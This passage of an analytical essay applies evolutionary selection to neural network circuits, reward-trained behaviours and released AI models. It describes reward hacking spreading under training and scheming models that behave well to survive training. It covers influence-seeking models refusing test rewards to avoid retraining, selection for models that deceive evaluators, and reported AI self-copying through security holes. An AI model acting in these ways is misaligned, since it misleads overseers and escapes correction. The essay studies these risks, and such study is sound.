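The growth rate per unit of strength is the same for both paths, so the ratio of their strengths never changes. If they start at 0.01 and 0.02, they end at 1/3 and 2/3. Random starting weights could easily produce the initial difference of 0.01, which grows to 1/3. If each path consisted of a single weight, both would gain the same amount and end at 0.495 and 0.505. With three weights in each path, the stronger path's share of the total strength also grows, and the same starting strengths end at about 0.12 and 0.88.

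A path's share is its strength divided by the total strength, and the shares of two-weight paths follow the replicator equation exactly. A path's fitness is −2 × dL/du, twice the rate at which strengthening it lowers the whole network's loss. If strengthening a path would raise the loss, its fitness is negative and it shrinks. So the mathematics of selection applies to the paths, but they are selected for lowering the network's loss.

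A head start can still favour the less useful path. Suppose the path that starts at 0.01 adds 1.1 to the output for each unit of strength, and the path with the head start adds 1. The path with the head start still ends up providing about 57% of the output. The training loss falls to zero whichever path provides more, but the difference could matter on new inputs if the path with the head start relied on a shortcut that happened to work in training.

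### Circuits that replace one another

The equation for the two paths is a simple case of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model species that compete for the same resources. IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, reports that competing representations inside a real network followed equations of this kind during training, and that a few measurements at the start predicted which would dominate. The institute leaves open whether this holds in deeper networks.

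Earlier work had described similar races. In 2022 Andrew Saxe and colleagues analysed a simplified class of deep networks in which pathways race to reduce the error, and those that serve several tasks tend to learn faster. In 2023 two groups used competition to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but handles new ones only much later. William Merrill and colleagues saw a small subnetwork take over from a larger, denser one. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued that a memorising circuit forms quickly, but a generalising circuit that forms more slowly can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it.

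In Varma's account, neither circuit gains by harming the network. Weight decay acts like a penalty that the developers add to the loss, and the generalising circuit wins because it does better on the loss and penalty combined. The group also predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that a network that had learned to generalise would go back to memorising if its training continued on a small enough set of examples. The outcome depended on which circuit scored better on the new data.

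Competing strategies in a network can also cooperate. In 2025 Aaditya Singh and colleagues studied small networks, similar to language models, that first learned to work out answers from examples in their input, then gradually lost that ability as another strategy replaced it. The two strategies shared some of their circuitry, and the early one could emerge quickly only if the later one was developing too. Two strategies in a network can use the same weights at the same time, which has no close equivalent in cell lineages.

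Shah and Khan (2026) apply selection to individual neurons more directly in *Pruning as Evolution*. They gave each of 768 neurons in an image classifier a "mass" that scaled its influence, and updated the masses by a replicator rule while gradient descent trained the weights. After training, they removed the neurons with the lowest masses. Removing 35% of the neurons lowered accuracy from about 98% to 95.5%, and removing half lowered it to about 88%.

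Shah and Khan describe this as selection driving weak neurons extinct, but no neuron's mass fell below 0.6, from a starting value of 1. Neurons disappeared only when the researchers removed them. The experiment used one small network, one set of handwritten digits and one random seed. It does not show that gradient descent selects neurons this way, because Shah and Khan added the replicator rule themselves.

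Unlike gradient descent, their rule also ignores whether strengthening a neuron would raise or lower the loss. A neuron's fitness is the absolute size of its effect on the loss, minus a small penalty on its mass, so two neurons of equal mass with equal and opposite effects get the same fitness. In principle a harmful neuron could gain mass, although the accompanying gradient descent would change its weights to limit the damage. A designer who wanted real conflict between the parts of a network and the whole could start with a rule like this.

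### Demons and hills

Wentworth worries about search processes that use only local information. Gradient descent is like a ball rolling down a landscape, unable to detect a steep drop on the far side of a small bump. If some bumps steer the ball towards places where those same bumps are taller, they will keep steering it, and bumps that steer more strongly will displace weaker ones. Wentworth calls the resulting structures demons, and suggests that managers can produce something similar by changing how their firm evaluates them so that looking good matters more than profit. He doesn't know what properties of a landscape allow demons to form.

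*Tessellating Hills* (2020) tested the idea in a simulation. Gradient descent, with a little random noise, adjusted 17 numbers. Raising one of them, x₀, steadily lowered the loss. Each of the other 16 controlled the strength of its own pattern of small hills, so changing one of these numbers a lot made its pattern more prominent. If a pattern happened to push the search in the direction that strengthened it, the movement and the pattern would reinforce each other.

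For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other numbers wandered. Then a combination of patterns began to reinforce itself and grew rapidly, though its growth slowed after step 3,500. From about step 4,000, the search was stuck in a valley and x₀ rose no further.

The simulation's creator calls the model "pretty contrived" and says it provides little evidence about how common demons are. A commenter who reproduced the effect with a single hill-pattern direction doubted that selection was involved, since the search might just have caught on the first ridge that wasn't exactly at right angles to x₀. Some random seeds produced no demon, which the creator took as a sign of selection, but the commenter thought such cases would become very rare with more dimensions. Another reader ran it with 1,000 dimensions instead of 16, and the search again seemed likely to get stuck.

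Getting stuck is an old problem in optimisation and doesn't require competition. The simulation would be better evidence of selection if it showed strong patterns repeatedly displacing weaker ones. Even then, the patterns would have gained because strengthening them lowered the loss at each step, apart from the noise. The harm would be that the search never reached better solutions. This conflict is weaker than the one in cancer, but it could occur in a real network too.

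### Experts that get all the work

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several subnetworks, the experts, and a small router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. This saves computing, but each expert learns only from the text it receives. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google described how experts that the router selects more often early in training improve faster, so the router selects them even more often, and the rest can remain nearly untrained.

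Suppose two experts start with errors of 0.50 and 0.51 on some kind of text, and training would bring the first down to 0.30 and the second to 0.20. A router that always picks the expert with the lower current error would never use the second, so the second would never be trained and the network's error would fall only to 0.30. The first expert keeps being chosen because it was chosen and trained earlier, even though the network would do better with the second.

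This is perhaps the closest that ordinary training comes to selection among parts that harms the whole. It can happen because each expert is either used or not, so the gradient doesn't show how well an unused expert would have done with practice. But the favoured expert isn't a cheat like a cancer cell, because it keeps its place by giving the lowest error available at the time and would lose it if its answers got worse than its rivals'.

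Developers police the problem by balancing the load. Google's Switch Transformer, from 2021, added a small multiple of this quantity to the loss:

N × Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the text that goes to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router assigns to it. With eight experts, the quantity is 1 if traffic is even and 8 if the router sends all the text to one expert with probability 1. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, mainly uses a different method, which lowers the routing scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones during training.

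Policing in bees evolved through slow selection among colonies, but engineers can add a balancing rule before training starts and change it when it fails. An even split of text among the experts is still a proxy, though. Eight experts can each receive an eighth of the text and all learn much the same thing, and a balancing rule that is too strong sends text to experts that handle it badly.

### Behaviours selected by reward

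Selection is easier to find among a model's behaviours than among its weights. In reinforcement learning, a model may answer the same question honestly on some attempts and cheat on others, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more common. Suppose a softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, converts each behaviour's score y(a) into π(a), the probability that the model chooses it. Raising one score by 0.1 relative to the others multiplies that behaviour's odds by about 1.1.

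Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward r̄ changes each score at the rate π(a)(r(a) − r̄), where r(a) is the reward for behaviour a. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, and this removes the extra factor π(a). The scores then rise at the rate r(a) − r̄, and the probabilities follow

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with behaviours as the types and reward as their fitness. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) finds that a version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, follows an equation of the same form in the limit of very small steps.

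Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts, and the reward is 1 for cheating and 0.6 for honest work. Under the replicator equation, the odds of cheating grow by a factor of about 1.5 per unit of training time, and cheating reaches half of all attempts after about 11.5 units. Under the ordinary gradient, the odds initially grow about 50 times more slowly because of the extra factor. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that this factor makes ordinary training slow to revive a behaviour that has become rare, even after circumstances change to make it the best choice. This could slow the spread of rare good behaviours as well as rare reward hacks.

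The behaviours in this example spread by earning reward, which is what the training process selects for, not by bypassing that process. The principal is therefore applying the proxy directly to the model's behaviours, and reward hacking can come to dominate without anything like the contest between cells and bodies.

Reward doesn't decide between behaviours that score equally, however. The replicator equation keeps their ratio fixed, as with the two equally useful paths, but Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the ordinary gradient favours whichever of the best-scoring behaviours was more common at the start. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, another 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the first correct answer has risen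 to about 92% and the second has fallen to about 7%.

Chance can also reduce variety. GRPO is a training method that scores each answer against others to the same question. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds that GRPO on average preserves the ratio between equally correct answers but doesn't protect it from random drift. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that GRPO amplifies small random differences in sampling, so that even three correct answers with equal starting probabilities collapse to one. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that correct answers that start out likelier gain more from training. The papers disagree about the average effect, but in all three a behaviour can spread further than an equally rewarded rival because it started out more common or was favoured by chance.

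That matters when the behaviours differ outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small model that answered multiple-choice questions in one of two styles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. The questions differed only in their labels. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer B questions, but training had selected a style that refused them. Training on B had the opposite effect.

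Another experiment used years instead of letters and built three styles, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The researchers made the 2025 style three times as common as the 2026 style in the transcripts used to build the model. They then trained the model on questions labelled 2025, which both styles answer correctly. It ended up using the 2025 style 81% of the time, close to the 75% that an unchanged three-to-one ratio would give. After more training on questions labelled 2026, it used the 2026 style 96% of the time. It still got none of the questions labelled 2027 right, because no style answered them.

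Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put these styles into the model, so the experiments show that such selection can happen but don't show that it happens often. In ordinary models, styles are harder to separate, and training can change a behaviour itself as well as how common it is.

### Patterns that help to get themselves selected

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) extends this reasoning from behaviours to the processes that produce them. It defines a cognitive pattern as any computation inside a model that influences the model's actions. Training strengthens patterns that lead to rewarded behaviour, which makes them more likely to influence what the model does after release. The paper calls a pattern a "motivation" if it favours actions expected to bring about some result, without claiming that the network contains anything like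 a human motive.

Several different motivations could earn the highest reward. A model might pursue reward itself, or its own continued influence. It might have a long-term aim unrelated to the task and behave well in training because it must survive training to pursue that aim. Mallen and Shlegeris call this scheming. Or it might have a patchwork of habits, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the grader in conversation. All of these could produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. If the reward is flawed, the motivation the developers intended may earn slightly less than any of them, since honest work sometimes scores lower than cheating.

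A pattern that pursues its own influence is the closest thing in a neural network to something selected for itself. It must normally earn reward during training, so its interests rarely conflict with the score. They do conflict if developers test a model by offering a high reward for harmful behaviour, intending to retrain it if it accepts. A model that seeks influence would refuse the reward that a reward-seeking model would accept, losing some of its score to stay in use. Refusing helps it only because developers use more than the training score to decide which models to keep.

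Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to always find the best-scoring motivation. Models keep many habits from pre-training, and many finish reinforcement learning without using hacks that would have scored higher, because they never tried them. Training may also favour simpler or faster computations. An early penalty can steer a model away from a whole family of hacks, so it never discovers the subtle one that would have worked. If the chance order of events in training matters a great deal, the behavioural selection model will predict little.

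A follow-up from May 2026, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes a larger omission. A capable model may reflect on its aims and revise them, and this could be the main source of its motivations. The follow-up also says that ideas passed between copies of a model will probably shape its aims, much as culture shapes people's.

Shared memory could allow real selection among parts, outside the weights. Suppose many copies of a model read and write the same collection of notes. A note that leads its readers to copy it into their own notes would spread even if it didn't improve their work, much as EURISKO's rule collected credit it hadn't earned. Gradient descent wouldn't remove the note, because it isn't a weight. The developers would have to notice and delete it, or train the model to ignore such notes.

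The most ambitious proposal about circuits within the weights comes from *Fruit of Preterition*, a June 2026 essay in a line of work its author calls coalitional Darwinism. The author hopes to apply an idea from biology, that chance can help groups become individuals, to circuits in language models, and guesses that circuits that detect anomalies might do the policing there. The essay leaves the mathematics for neural networks to later posts. Noise from small batches of training data could plausibly supply the chance. Finding what a circuit gains by conflict is harder, because gradient descent rewards a circuit only for lowering the loss.

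## Selection among released AI models

Gradient descent controls a network's weights only during training. After release, companies keep some models and retire others, users choose among them, and developers build new ones partly from what worked before. Lewontin's three conditions for selection (variation, heredity and differential success) could therefore hold for models and for the prompts people use with them.

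### What varies and what gets copied

Released AI models come in many variants. Companies offer several versions of each model, and outside developers adapt the open ones with further training, known as fine-tuning. Users can also write prompts that give a model a persona, a character with its own name and manner.

Traits pass from one model to another in several ways, including distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released small models made this way. It had trained other companies' open models on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its own R1 model.

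Distillation can also pass on unintended traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, and the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, so hidden traits seem more likely to pass between versions of one company's model than between models from different companies.

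Developers also copy each other's methods. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich point out that improvements move freely between companies, which mixes the lineages of AI models, and they think this weakens natural selection. That may be true of selection among models, but a training method that raises ratings can spread through the whole industry without any company failing, as sales practices can among banks.

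Models clearly differ in success, and leaderboards show how companies pursue it. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points above the average. A company that published only that score would make its model look better than it is. Meta's published entry, an experimental version tuned for conversation, came second, while the publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

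### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

In August 2025, about three months after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users campaigned to get it back. Some missed its help with writing, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and soon afterwards made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

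GPT-4o is a fair example of selection by attachment. It lasted six months longer because people were attached to it, and its successor took on some of its manner, although OpenAI said its tests found no increase in flattery. Probably more people wanted the old model than the 0.1% who chose it, since users who didn't pay couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% of 100 million daily users would be 100,000 people, and many of them cared a great deal. Users for whom GPT-4o was slightly worse had no reason to campaign for its removal.

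Attachment is itself a proxy. People can be attached to a model because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and OpenAI couldn't tell which from a petition. It would have learned more by letting randomly chosen users keep the model and comparing them with users who lost it.

### Personas that users pass on

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), the writer Adele Lopez described personas that had appeared in many people's chats, mostly with GPT-4o, and that often talked about spirals and AI consciousness. Users posted prompts, which Lopez called seeds, to produce the same kind of persona in a new chat, sometimes on another company's model.

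A persona that encourages people to share its prompt could spread for that reason alone, even if it didn't help its users. It would last only if each person who adopted it led, on average, at least one more person to adopt it. If the average were 0.8, each starting user would lead to about five users in total, including the first, before the persona died out. Lopez's examples show that people pass such prompts on, but we can't tell from forum posts how many readers used them, or whether the personas that encouraged sharing most spread furthest.

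| Route | Documented | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Developers use it, and hidden traits can pass between related models in experiments | A harmful trait has spread this way among released models |
| Copying between companies | Companies publish and reuse training methods | Methods that please users spread faster than methods that help them |
| Leaderboards | Meta tested many versions before a release | Rankings largely decide which models people use |
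| Attachment | A campaign brought back GPT-4o | Later models have inherited whatever made some users dependent |
| Shared personas | Users post prompts that recreate them | Personas that urge sharing displace those that don't |

### A new model every two weeks

Selection among AI models can happen quickly when companies release them often. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that the model, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth in seven weeks. At that pace, roughly one release every two weeks, a two-year study of users' skills or health would span about 50 releases.

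Suppose 10% of the models in use have a trait that users like but that slowly harms them, and each round of releases raises the odds of the trait by 5%. The trait would spread to half of all models after 45 rounds. With a round every two weeks, this would take 90 weeks, so the two-year study would report too late to prevent it. With one round a year, it would take 45 years, and the study would report in plenty of time.

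Google's release pace probably makes inheritance look faster than it is, because two models released weeks apart may share a base model, rather than one being descended from the other. Prompts can change much faster than models, since a user can copy one, alter it and post the result in an afternoon.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) makes the best-known argument that such selection will end badly. He claims that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, that competition may make selection a dominant force in their development, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

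The claim that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions is the least disputed because the conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks notes that inheritance doesn't require exact copying. A new model only has to resemble an old one, and it may do so even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse data and methods. But web browsers, one of his examples, also meet the conditions, and the main result in their case was better browsers.

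Hendrycks's claim about competition is more open to doubt. He expects companies that let AI systems make decisions with little checking to outcompete those that don't. He also expects people to have less influence over the next generation of AI systems once these systems help design their successors. As evidence that competition has already eroded safety, he contrasts Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, with today's neural networks, which even their developers don't fully understand.

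Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer while airlines competed, and that nuclear power became safer too. Passengers avoid airlines with bad records, and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. A plane crash is also sudden, obvious and easy to connect with an airline, so the history of aviation is more reassuring about AI accidents of that kind than about a chatbot that gradually weakens people's skills.

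The claim about selfishness depends heavily on Hendrycks's definition of selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. He suggests two ways such behaviour could give a system an advantage. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of an agent told never to break it, plus some more, and a system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off. GPT-4o fits the second pattern, since its users' attachment delayed its removal, though nothing suggests that the model was trying to cause the delay.

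Extra options help an agent only if it uses them well and its customers don't mind. A bank might pay more for an agent that never breaks the law, because the bank would have to answer for the agent's crimes. The definition of selfishness is also very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, even though it may be doing exactly what its owner asked. So selection could favour this kind of selfishness without favouring systems that resist human control.

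Animals sometimes evolve to cooperate, mainly with relatives or with partners that cooperate in return. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from far more capable AI systems. His doubt is plausible for such systems, but it has little bearing on current models, which depend on people for electricity, hardware and permission to run.

### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including breeding, but the selfishness of wild animals comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient rather than selfish. Developers likewise decide which AI models to build and release, so the models are domesticated and their traits depend on what the developers want. Those traits could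 include aggression, as in some fighting dogs and some military AI. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can fail too. Breeders can test only how an AI system behaves, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited security holes to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues don't attribute this ability to evolution, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

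They have also argued that developers aren't the only ones who select models. A company may select a model for docility, and a platform that uses it may then select for engagement. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, as it was among medieval farmers. He says that choosing AI for engagement may do harm, as designing cigarettes to be addictive did, but that in both cases the harm comes from human motives such as profit.

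This is a good reply to the claim that AI will become selfish, but accepting it means conceding a lot about proxies. Cigarette makers chose products that sold, and those products killed smokers. Breeding protects only what the breeder looks for and cares about. Dog breeders gave pugs the flat faces that buyers liked, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich mention crop breeding that accidentally made potatoes poisonous.

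Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That would be hard for open models, which anyone can download and copy. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators first need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

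### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers select for an audience's approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. A second method, "text feedback", also trained it to predict the audience's comments on each message.

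Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new items for falsehoods and other faults. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain, in percentage points | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
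| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The instructions told the models to stay truthful, but falsehoods increased in five of the six rows. Most of the changes are small. If the models wrote one message for each of the 1,024 test items in a task, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is unlikely to be chance. El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across all five measures and both models, faults rose in nine of ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and training had no effect, at least nine would show a rise only about 1% of the time.

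The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different methods. The method that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The other method, text feedback, gained slightly less and increased misrepresentation by 14%.

It is also unclear whether deception caused the extra sales. Under the simpler method, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its win rate barely changed. Part of that increase may be a side effect of retraining. Training another copy on messages picked at random would show how much of the increase comes from retraining alone.

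The models did become more persuasive to real people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description 520 times, or 56%. They said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't measure how they would have felt after finding that an invented feature was missing. In the RLHS shopping experiment, ratings of the misleading chatbot fell sharply after such a discovery.

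### Passing beliefs down the generations

El and Zou trained each model once, so they couldn't observe what would happen over many generations. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated this with a population of imaginary models. Each has a fixed number of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and a signal, which is how good it looks on a safety test. A model's fitness F is the average signal of the beliefs that the test questions pick up. Its chance of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to

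e^(βF)

where β is the strength of selection. With β at 15, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen. Its offspring inherit its beliefs.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its value negative. When value and signal follow bell curves centred on zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

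This share is 25% if the test is uninformative (ρ = 0) and about 10% if ρ is 0.8. Selection increased it to about 35% with the uninformative test and left it at zero with a perfect test.

A later version divides beliefs into three clusters. Benign beliefs average 0.7 for both value and signal, and neutral ones average 0.1 for value and 0.2 for signal. Deceptive ones average −0.7 for value but 0.7 for signal, so they score as well as benign ones on the test. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, deceptive beliefs made up an average of 31.8% of the final population's beliefs.

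Part of this increase could come simply from removing neutral beliefs. If the other 90% were split equally between benign and neutral beliefs, and selection removed every neutral one, the deceptive cluster would make up 10 of the remaining 55, or 18%. The comparison also exaggerates the rise, because the 10% covers one cluster, while the 31.8% covers every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral cluster. If values and signals varied within each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), about 24% of beliefs would count as deceptive by the second measure before selection began.

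Stronger selection mattered more when beliefs could also mutate. Under the strongest selection, mutation raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96, while the average true value was slightly below zero. Among the remedies Eicher tried, making the test's signal track true value more closely over time reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. On its own, changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs reduced true value. The two remedies and mutation together cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and left test scores about the same.

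*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) shows mathematically that selection increases both an AI system's real ability and its skill at deceiving evaluators if its fitness is the sum of the two and they are inherited independently.

In Eicher's simulation, beliefs act independently and keep the same value in almost every version, and all testers use the same standard. More importantly, a harmful belief has no consequences for a model after release, so no customer leaves and nobody sues. The simulation therefore describes what could happen without correction, and the main dispute is whether correction comes in time.

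### What holds selection back

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so selection among those models can't reliably favor small advantages. As with the 20 banks, luck matters more when there are few competitors, and with ten model families it would mostly outweigh an advantage of less than about 10%. Smaller advantages could matter among the millions of fine-tuned models and prompts, although most of those reach few people.

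Developers also select against faults they can see, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. Boudry cites an argument that AI companies are competing to improve alignment, because newer models score better on alignment tests. The higher scores are encouraging, though some of the improvement may come from training for the tests. Businesses that buy AI also have reasons to avoid models that make costly mistakes. This pressure is strongest when the buyer suffers the harm and can tell which model caused it.

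### How late correction came at Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, faced pressure from courts, regulators and the market. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched the company in 2021, and that it was soon worth $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it, alleging that the platform was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families then also sued.

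The company announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That was about a year after Garcia's lawsuit and three years after the platform opened to the public. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including hers, and on 12 October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy.

The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs together with possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) emphasises how much cash the company was losing. The company also had to compete with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A company with harmless chatbots but the same costs and rivals might have failed too.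 The restriction on minors is better evidence of correction, since it came after the lawsuits and dealt with the harm they alleged.

Even if the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, it came too late to affect some of the people who had gained most. Both founders returned to Google in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, in a deal reportedly worth about $2.7 billion that also paid off early investors. Lawsuits also hurt small companies more. A hypothetical $20 million settlement would be 20% to 40% of the $50 million to $100 million in assets that Character.AI listed when it filed for bankruptcy, but would hardly matter to Google.

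A failed company's product can carry on under a new owner, whereas an animal's cells normally die with it. In December 2026 Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform at auction. If the court approves the sale, the service will keep running, but without the accounts of users under 18. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

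Boudry and Friederich illustrate market discipline with the airline Pan Am. The 1988 bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Everyone knew within hours that the plane had been destroyed, but Pan Am didn't file for bankruptcy until about two years later. The families who sued Character.AI first had to find out what their children had been discussing with a chatbot. The company settled those five cases before any court ruled on whether the chatbot was responsible, so other developers have no judgment to guide them.
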